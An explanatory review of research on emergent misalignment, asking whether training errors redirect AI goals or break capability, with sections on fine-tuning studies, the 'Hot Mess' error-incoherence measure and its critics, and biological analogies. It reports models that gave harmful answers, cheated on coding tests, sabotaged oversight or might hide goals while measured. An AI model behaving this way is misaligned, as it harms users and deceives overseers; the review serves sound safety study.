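By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the results were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) regraded one collection of answers in *Position*, they got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grading model and how they treated borderline scores.

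Later in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice to take up extreme sports. Training on this advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code and left the models more coherent. It caused misalignment even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% for models trained on the same three kinds of advice.

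In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers side by side. They trained four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and control copies on good answers from the same fields. Each model then answered each of Betley and colleagues' eight questions about 30 times. The rates in the table are averages across the three fields.

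| Model and parameters | Misaligned after flawed data | Incoherent after flawed data | Misaligned after good data | Incoherent after good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.9% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 21.0% | 11.8% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.2% | 5.4% | 0% | 1.3% |

Misaligned answers outnumbered incoherent ones in all twelve models trained on flawed data. Compared with good data, flawed data raised the share of misaligned answers by about 24 percentage points and the share of incoherent ones by about 7. Measured by answers, this error therefore redirected the models more than three times as often as it damaged their capability. About two-thirds of the answers were neither misaligned nor incoherent.

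The largest model gave the most misaligned answers and the fewest incoherent ones, which would fit the idea that capable models are harder to break. But one model is weak evidence, especially since it is also from a newer generation than the others.

Other models gave incoherent answers more often. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen flawed datasets. The average share of coherent answers fell in every model. It fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, although that model became only moderately misaligned. At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed in coherence or alignment. Domingues and colleagues suspect their training method could not reach much of that model's unusual architecture.

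Common research methods also hide some of the breakage. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 18 misaligned. Its misalignment rate is 18%. If researchers discard the incoherent answers first, as Domingues and colleagues did, the rate becomes 18 out of 60, or 30%. Domingues and colleagues report the loss of coherence separately, but Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new ones. When they used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect advice, the models became more incoherent as training went on, so the researchers measured misalignment at the last point where incoherence was still below 5%. This is reasonable for studying misalignment, but their published rates leave out the later stage of training, when the same error made the models more incoherent.

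### What happened to general ability

A model that has lost some of its knowledge or reasoning ability could still give a coherent but harmful answer. Gupta and colleagues argue that few studies have tested thoroughly for such losses.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on Betley and colleagues' code. The average alignment score fell from 92 to 56 after training on insecure code, but only to 89 after training on secure code. None of the four scored detectably lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, but with only 228 questions, the test could easily have missed a drop of two or three points. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also studied emergent misalignment, compared models on eight ability tests and found similar scores on most of them.

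*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), however, found that GPT-4.1 scored 16 points lower on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, after training on insecure code. A copy trained on examples of reward hacking lost 20 points, but one trained on examples with written reasoning added lost only 9. Part of the loss may therefore have come from a habit of answering without working through the problem. Most of the other fine-tuned models in the study lost nothing.

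In the study by Domingues and colleagues, six of the eight models changed by less than two points on average across three ability tests. The most misaligned model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 points, so lost ability may explain part of its high misalignment score. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much and ended up far less misaligned than Ministral-3-14B. Models with no measurable loss of ability also gave many harmful answers, so lost ability is unlikely to be the main cause.

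### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a more ordinary mistake, using coding tests that let a model cheat, had a similar effect. They told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by training them on documents describing them. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, although they had been rewarded only for passing coding tests.

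In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at AISI, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They report that the models learned to cheat in most runs, but that wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the models that knew about the cheats only from documents, the highest average misbehaviour rate across six tests was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the model misbehaved 65% of the time. Its average on the other five was about 2.4%. A comparison model that could not cheat during training also drifted towards misbehaviour, so it is unclear how much the cheating contributed.

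In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the score before reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not found. Golechha and colleagues also had to correct Anthropic's tests, which sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misaligned. Without that correction, some damage to capability would have looked like redirection toward wrong goals.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, though the models did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Rewarding a model for incorrect advice did cause broad misalignment. Faulty tests can evidently lead to wider misbehaviour, but seem to do so less reliably than harmful examples.

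### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve openly available models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. This fits the results of Domingues and colleagues, who trained eight models with at most 70 billion parameters on insecure code. On average, those models gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. But size isn't the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found a strong effect in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Training on harmful medical advice, which is closer in subject to questions about hurting people, affected all twelve of Schreiber and Goldstein's models.

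The length of training also mattered. When insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. Stopping early could therefore produce a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier.

Misalignment can also depend on features of the training examples that have little to do with how harmful they are, such as format and length. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same content either as requests for advice or as code, and the code versions caused about half as much misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment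 and protect the model against more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

Wang and colleagues also found that just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But such corrections may not work in every situation. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The resulting models seemed aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often if the mixture had contained more insecure code.

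Another attempt, described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), aimed to change what cheating meant to a model before it learned to cheat. The model was trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but it still became misaligned after it learned to cheat on programming problems. Both results suggest that training meant to improve a model's behaviour can change it in some contexts and have little effect in others.

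### A shared character or an easier solution

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. Code with hidden security holes is more typical of a malicious or mocking character than of a helpful assistant, so training on it moves the model towards characters who behave badly on every subject.

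Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of patterns, called features. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models. Vetter and colleagues raised the misalignment rate of an aligned Gemma 3 model to 62% by strengthening a single feature, compared with at most 35% from harmful training data. Strengthening randomly chosen features in the other three models had almost no such effect.

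A second explanation is that behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly only when writing code. Costa and Vicente summarise this work as suggesting that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one task. To learn the narrow behaviour, the model must treat coding requests differently from all others, and nothing in the training data rewards that. Similarly, training in CoinRun never distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

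The two explanations are compatible, because adopting an existing character may make the broad solution easy. But Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping results count against a simple version of the second explanation. If the broad solution were always easier, misalignment should appear at the same time as the insecure code, but in most of their affected models it appeared later.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general switch to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer questions got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A model that was only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. In one test, they found the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure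 code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, which became more misaligned. These results are good reasons to doubt that all flawed data activates the same character, though different data might activate different ones.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers an explanation closer to breakage, in which fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. If that were the whole cause, fine-tuning should cause less misalignment in a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole cause.

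Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code, so much of the increase came from fine-tuning itself. If they are right, the same error moves the model towards harmful behaviour and partly breaks its ability to play a character.

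### Is this a typical error, and is it a goal?

Researchers created most of these datasets deliberately, using language models to write thousands of bad answers, so they differ from an ordinary mistake. Vetter and colleagues looked for a natural equivalent in a million web pages and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on the pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A developer who accidentally includes some unpleasant web pages is therefore less likely to cause misalignment than the experiments with model-written data might suggest.

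But the training examples do not have to be harmful. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. After training on crude but harmless jokes about bodily functions, the figure was 4.5%. Developers also increasingly train models on text written by other models, the kind of text that caused misalignment most reliably. Anthropic's faulty coding tests are even closer to an accident, although its researchers had told the models about the cheats.

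Another objection is that most answers remain normal. A model that gives harmful advice to one user in twenty could still do a lot of damage. But the objection is stronger against the claim that the model has acquired a goal, because a goal has to produce the same kind of result reliably. Domingues and colleagues found that models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions often differed in what they did wrong. For example, one was more deceptive and another was more discriminatory.

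Even a single model can be inconsistent. Graham and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 twenty times to describe itself, and its answers were all compatible. The copy trained on insecure code described five incompatible identities. On a larger set of unambiguous questions with high stakes or obvious answers, fine-tuned models contradicted themselves much more often than ordinary ones. Each answer could still pass the usual coherence test, which is applied to one answer at a time.

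Training on insecure code therefore only partly redirects a model. It makes harmful answers much more common than training on secure code does, so the errors tend in one direction. But the model still usually answers normally, and when it does not, it gives contradictory accounts of itself. This makes it much less consistent than the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the level.

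## Measuring whether model errors are consistent or random

Repeating a task many times helps distinguish a wrong goal from lost capability, because a system pursuing a wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this consistency and applied it to leading language models of mid-2025. They asked whether AI systems will fail by pursuing goals nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

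The idea came from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors, who informally surveyed 14 scientists in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, or how well each entity's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, though, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The survey may also have partly measured how well people understand each entity's behaviour. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic, because people can follow fewer of its reasons.

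### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the right answer to a question is t, and a model's answers x vary from one attempt to the next around an average m. Its average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (x − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (x − m)²

error = bias² + variance

Expanding the square also produces a term 2(m − t) × average of (x − m), but this is zero because deviations from an average always cancel out. Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share that changes:

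error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

With a target of 10, three models might score as follows.

| Model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 or 10, equally often | 8.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The top two models are equally inaccurate, but averaging helps only one of them. Averaging nine independent answers from the model that varies between 7 and 13 would cut its variance from 9 to 1, whereas the average of nine 7s is still 7. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with OpenAI's o4-mini that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stays the same. Agents usually can't use this remedy because they can't average several attempts at an irreversible action.

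Multiple-choice answers have no natural average, so the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option. Their main results use KL divergence, the measure in GPT-2's training penalty, in place of squared distance. For programming tasks, they scored each automated test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test with probability p, then

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p),

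and dividing variance by error leaves p. On a single test, error-incoherence is therefore just the pass rate. A model that makes the same programming mistake in nine attempts out of ten scores 0.1, and a model that makes that mistake in one attempt out of ten scores 0.9. Across many tests, the score is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails most. So a model can become more "incoherent" by making an identical mistake less often.

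### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in several sizes. The tasks were GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions), the general knowledge test MMLU, 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Each model attempted each task about 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes the effect of changing those examples as well as the randomness in how a model picks words.

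In all these tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Bias and variance were both higher on the GPQA questions that made models reason longest, but variance grew faster.

Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions need more reasoning. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper called the result trivial, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason to expect consistent misbehaviour to grow with them. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the others, and their errors were much less consistent. Difficulty cannot explain that gap, although a model may reason for longer because an attempt is already going wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every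 model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning is probably not harmful in itself.

The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into groups by how much reasoning they required. Larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and variance. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where variance fell more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions. The length of the reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

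### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

Another experiment tested whether a network learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal reliably. The researchers wrote an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. At every step, the program moved a fixed distance downhill. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each step from the current position. They then let each network take 2,048 steps by itself from 4,096 starting points, and measured the bias and variance of where it ended up.

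As networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* interprets this as evidence that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions. If that held generally, it would count against Bensinger's claim that small errors destroy good goals more easily than they destroy intelligence.

However, the experiment is a weak test of that claim. Every training path led to the correct lowest point, so the networks had no proxy to learn instead. They also always chose the most likely digit when writing a step, so two runs from the same point would have been identical. The variance therefore seems to reflect differences between starting points rather than chance.

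The main published criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, adds that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. A network that stalls partway down the bowl misses the target without pursuing a different one. Some of the bias that disappeared in larger networks was probably this kind of failure. A commenter replied that the result is still evidence, of uncertain strength, that models learn the right target first.

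### Harm, broken models and hidden goals

The same essay objects that error-incoherence does not measure how much harm the consistent part of an error does. Suppose a model has a bias² of 9. Its error-incoherence is 0 if it has no variance and 0.9 if it has a variance of 81, but the consistent part of its error is the same either way. In the discussion below the essay, one of the paper's authors answered that a model whose errors are nearly all variance is still safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary across copies of the model and over time. That is reasonable if the bias is tiny in absolute terms, but high error-incoherence alone does not show that it is.

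Readers of the 2023 survey had raised a similar problem. One commented on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that the argument seemed to imply that weaker agents have nothing to fear from stronger but less coherent ones. Sohl-Dickstein had already suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. In an invented example, an agent with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while an agent with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

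The essay's other main objection is that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent. The author who replied agreed. The problem is worse for programming tasks, because the researchers measured variation in test results rather than in the code. An agent that writes different nonsense every time and one that skilfully pursues a wrong goal both have zero variance if they fail every test, so this score can't distinguish complete breakage from complete redirection.

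The critic and the author also disagreed about models that hide their goals. The author argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. In an exchange with another commenter, the critic wrote that deceptive models could look friendly while researchers were measuring them. The critic is right that a test can detect bias only in the situations it includes. CoinRun agents, which were not deceptive, made no consistent mistake while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

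### The claims about future AI and the authors' reply

The paper's abstract predicts that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The critic thought that experiments on exam questions, programming tasks and tiny networks did not justify this prediction, and that the paper had described its results on size selectively. The author replied that two of the three settings showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the survey and the imitation optimizer, and the results were mixed in the only setting that measured actual language models.

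Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for their forecast. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next according to a rule, and optimizers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. The essay's answer was that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. The author accepted this and said it was the point, since developers have to work for every useful property. So rarity alone doesn't show whether reliable optimization or the right goal is harder to achieve.

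In another reply, one author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. This author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and promised to revise the paper and its blog post. The author who defended the paper apologised for the blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

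The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". It drops the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" and now says that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. The paper now mostly writes "error-incoherence". The abstract on the website of ICLR, which accepted the paper, describes the effect of model size as "task and experiment dependent". But both versions of the abstract still extrapolate to a forecast about industrial accidents, and both still describe larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings.

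### What causes inconsistent errors?

*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another response, argues that the error-incoherence score mixes three causes of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation but choose badly because its values are wrong. The essay proposes rerunning failed attempts, first with the forgotten information placed just before the decision, then with an explicit opportunity to ask for more. Failures that persist after both changes would point to wrong values. The author expects few of these but has not run the test. It would separate lost capability from a wrong goal more directly than error-incoherence does.

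Graham and colleagues also suggest that a perfectly consistent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent has no preference between the options. Hägele and colleagues published an example in which Sonnet 4, answering a question about being disconnected, switched between two options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it had some of the highest variance in the dataset. The switching could reflect confusion about goals, an unclear question, or indifference.

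Graham and colleagues chose their 175 unambiguous questions to limit these explanations, and asked each model every question 20 times. A second model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If the share of answers in group k is pₖ, then

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and the effective number of positions is e^H.

A model that always takes one position scores 1, and a model that divides its answers evenly between two scores 2. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. The GPT-4.1 copy trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4 (H = 0.89). In a separate experiment with politically slanted economics answers, mixing ordinary data into the training set restored consistency.

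The questions tested stable opinions and self-descriptions more than difficult reasoning, so these results don't rule out erratic errors on hard problems. But Graham and colleagues also reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size. One likely reason is that those measures count all answers, including correct ones. A larger model can be more consistent overall because it is right more often, even if its remaining errors vary more.

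Later studies of agents took related measurements that partly support the finding about length. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on office software and found that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks involving several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one personnel task three times with very different results, including a score of zero. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three of its runs. The study attributes the variation to the number of decisions in a long task, since an early difference can change the rest of the run.

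*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a more gradual drift in agents from 11 model families. When a model succeeded at a task in only some runs, its failed runs tended to drift away from the usual successful sequence of steps. When it failed every time, its steps varied less, and the study treats this as a sign of missing capability. A consistent error can thus come from a missing capability rather than a wrong goal. By contrast, *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading agents behaved about as consistently on hard tasks as on easy ones, though it compared their general way of working, not their errors.

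### Errors in the goal itself

Nearly all this evidence concerns models failing at tasks with a correct specification. Hägele and colleagues believed that their own tasks contained no meaningful error in the goal, and they divided bias into two parts to show what such an error would change:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective).

Training can shrink the first part, along with variance, but it has no way of shrinking the second. Suppose a developer wants the answer 10 and mistakenly trains a model to answer 7. The model might improve like this:

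| Stage of training | Model's answers | Error against the intended 10 | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 or 11, equally often | 25 | 0.64 |
| Later | 6 or 8, equally often | 10 | 0.1 |
| Finished | Always 7 | 9 | 0 |

As the model gets better at the task it was given, its errors become entirely consistent. Hägele and colleagues expected this too and worried that a badly specified objective would cause most of the error as models became more capable. Their forecast of industrial accidents therefore applies to systems whose developers specified the goal correctly, and they concluded that faulty rewards deserve relatively more attention. OpenAI's reversed GPT-2 fits this account because its output was consistently bad by the raters' standard.

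The measure could still help classify design errors if researchers deliberately introduced an error and reported bias and variance separately, before and after. An error that mainly raised variance would have made the system less reliable, while one that mainly raised bias would have moved it toward some other result, which could be a wrong goal or a fixed, useless answer. Arithmetic would be a good place to start because its answers are numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. Egashira and colleagues have already trained models with checkers that accepted near misses on one side or both sides of the correct sum. The one-sided checker should mostly add bias and the two-sided one mostly variance, which researchers could test by collecting repeated answers from the trained models.

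## Mutations, misled animals and the argument from human evolution

Biologists can put an error at every position in a protein and record the effect of each, a complete count of the kind AI researchers mostly lack. Natural selection doesn't design anything, so mutations are not literally design errors, but living things have parts with evident functions, and a mutation can destroy a function or turn working parts to a different one. Animals can also keep all their skills but apply them to the wrong object when their surroundings change. Some writers on AI think this has happened to humans and will happen to advanced AI.

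### What most mutations do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, normally of 20 kinds, that folds into a shape suited to some job in the cell. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, most with a single amino acid replaced, and let the cells that carry them compete. They sequence the DNA before and after to see which versions became more common and which rarer.

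*Variant effect predictions capture some aspects of deep mutational scanning experiments* analyses 22 datasets from such scans, covering 18 proteins and 68,447 variants. In 19 of the datasets, harmful replacements outnumbered beneficial ones by factors of 1.5 to 22.5, so between 60% and 96% of the replacements with a clear effect were harmful. *High-Resolution Sequence-Function Mapping of Full-Length Proteins* reports that only about 2% of replacements improve the function an engineer wants, while the rest are harmful or neutral.

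An error's position was not enough to predict its effect. On average across the 22 datasets, 66% of positions had some replacements that helped and others that did harm.

So random changes to proteins, like random bit flips in language models, mostly do nothing or do damage. But the scans are little help in estimating how many mutations redirect a protein. If a mutation makes an enzyme act on a different molecule, a test of the enzyme's original function will give it a low score, just as it would for an enzyme that no longer works at all.

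Another kind of scan has the opposite limitation, because it measures how much of a protein is present in the cell but not what the protein does there. *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains* describes a library of 1,230,584 variants in 1,248 domains, the parts of a protein that fold as units. The researchers attached each variant to a fragment of an enzyme that cells need, so that cells containing more of the variant grew faster.

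| Mutated enzyme | Test of original function | Test of abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Works as before | Normal | Normal |
| Falls apart | Low | Low |
| Stays intact and acts on a different molecule | Low | Normal |
| Stays intact and does nothing | Low | Normal |

Running both tests would separate the enzymes that fell apart from the rest. To find the redirected ones, researchers would also have to test for the new function, which requires some idea of what it might be. Developers who test an AI system only on its intended task have the same difficulty.

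### Legs on the head and eyes on the wing

Some genes control the activity of many others, and errors involving these genes can produce a well-formed body part in the wrong place. The best-known example is a fruit fly with legs where its antennae should be. The gene Antennapedia is normally active in the middle of the body, where legs belong. In one mutant, a piece of chromosome broke and rejoined in reverse, which put the gene under the control of a foreign promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. According to *Homeotic Genes*, this promoter activates Antennapedia in the developing antennae, which then become legs.

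Building a leg takes many genes, and a single mutation could hardly have created all the instructions, so they were already there. *Specification and Patterning of Drosophila Appendages* explains that antennae and legs share a similar developmental programme, and that Antennapedia converts each part of the antenna into the corresponding leg segment.

In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring produced a similar effect on purpose. They switched on the *eyeless* gene in the tissue that becomes a fly's wings, legs and antennae, and extra eyes grew there with a full set of light-sensing cells. *Modeling congenital disease and inborn errors of development in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that the human version of the gene also works in flies. The eyes it produces are fly eyes, so the gene seems to select a programme that the fly's own genes then carry out.

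Errors in a control gene can also simply destroy capability. *Retinal Expression of the Drosophila eyes absent Gene* (Weasner, Weasner and colleagues, 2016) reports that flies lacking another gene in the same network have no compound eyes, while forcing that gene on in other tissues can produce extra ones. The outcome depends on whether the error silences the gene or activates a working copy in the wrong place. Even one mutation can do both. Flies with one copy of the rearranged Antennapedia gene grow legs on their heads, but embryos with two copies die early.

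A control gene doesn't work everywhere, either. In *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism*, researchers switched on the eyeless gene across a large area of developing wing, and light-sensing cells appeared only along a boundary where a second signal was strong. When another team put a tubeworm's version of the gene into flies, the flies died before adulthood, some with no eyes and most of the head missing (*Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm*). *Drosophila relics hobo and hobo-MITEs transposons as raw material* describes a mutation in a related fly whose carriers range from having normal antennae to having legs in their place. About 6% of the flies also have eyes on those legs.

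The flies suggest that a small error can redirect a system if one component directs many others, and those others are intact and still respond to the faulty direction. Reward functions and system prompts are components of this kind. The system is more likely to break if the error makes the directing component unreadable or if the parts it directs are missing.

Random errors will rarely meet those conditions. A fruit fly has roughly 14,000 genes, and only eight belong to Antennapedia's family of body-plan genes. If mutations hit all genes equally often, about one in 1,750 would land on one of those eight, and most of those would damage the gene or do nothing. Developers' mistakes are less random, because developers edit rewards and prompts all the time.

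The analogy doesn't extend to goals, because although a leg on a fly's head is well built, the fly doesn't use it to pursue anything.

### Beetles on bottles and turtles under street lamps

Animal behaviour gives closer parallels to a wrong goal. Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* fly one or two metres above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in September 1981.

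Gwynne and Rentz then placed four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their result that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes and that six males in all mounted the bottles. The males stayed on until the researchers removed them. Gwynne and Rentz had also found one male that clung to its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

In 1983, Gwynne and Rentz suggested that males responded to the bottle's brown glass and to light reflecting from small bumps near its base, which resembled a female's wing covers. The males could still fly, search, recognise a particular kind of object from the air, land on it and hold on. The only failure was that these cues no longer reliably indicated a female. Until people began leaving bottles in the bush, a shiny, brown, dimpled object of the right sort had presumably always been a female. The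 test was small and included no real females for comparison, so it does not show that males prefer bottles to females.

Sea turtles that hatch at night face a similar problem. They crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on an undeveloped beach is over the water. Street lamps or a hotel can be brighter, and then the hatchlings crawl inland, where many dry out or are killed by predators or cars. They can still crawl towards the brightest light as well as ever, but doing so no longer takes them to the sea.

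Biologists who study hatchlings call them *misoriented* when they crawl steadily in the wrong direction and *disoriented* when they wander or go in circles. Artificial light can cause either. This distinction is very close to the one between redirection and breakage.

Nobody has counted how often a change in surroundings misleads animals in this way and how often it simply kills them. Published examples may overstate how common misdirection is, because magazines are far more likely to report on a beetle attracted to a beer bottle than on one that starves.

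A male beetle that spends the afternoon trying to mate with a bottle fathers fewer offspring, but he never learns this. Instead, the species changes over generations, as males less attracted to bottles leave more descendants. Whether a mistake about goals gets corrected therefore depends on whether, and how quickly, its consequences affect the process that shapes those goals.

### Why skill might carry over when goals do not

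Humans are the most debated case because they have carried their skills further from their original environment than any other animal. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. People generally want food, sex, friendship and status, which tended to increase fitness in their ancestors' environment, rather than fitness itself. They have since used their intelligence to invent contraception, and now often use it to have sex without reproducing.

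In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, predicts the same for AI. He expects that some AI system will eventually become skilled far outside its training, in fields such as physics, biotechnology and psychology, and that its alignment (the match between its goals and the ones its developers intended) will fail at the same moment. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

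MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives the clearest reason to expect skill and alignment to diverge. Questions about what the environment is like and which actions have which effects have roughly one set of right answers. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which hurt its performance, and training corrects the belief. But many different goals are internally consistent, and training does not penalize a goal that has fit the training score on every case so far, however badly it fits later ones.

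A delivery robot illustrates the difference. If the robot wrongly believes that a bridge is open, every route over the bridge fails, whatever the parcel and whoever the customer, so training will soon remove the error. But suppose the robot has learned to deliver each parcel to the nearest red door, because every customer in training happened to have one. No delivery fails during training, so the error isn't corrected. In a new town, the robot will still be able to read maps and cross roads, and it will use those abilities to deliver parcels to the wrong houses.

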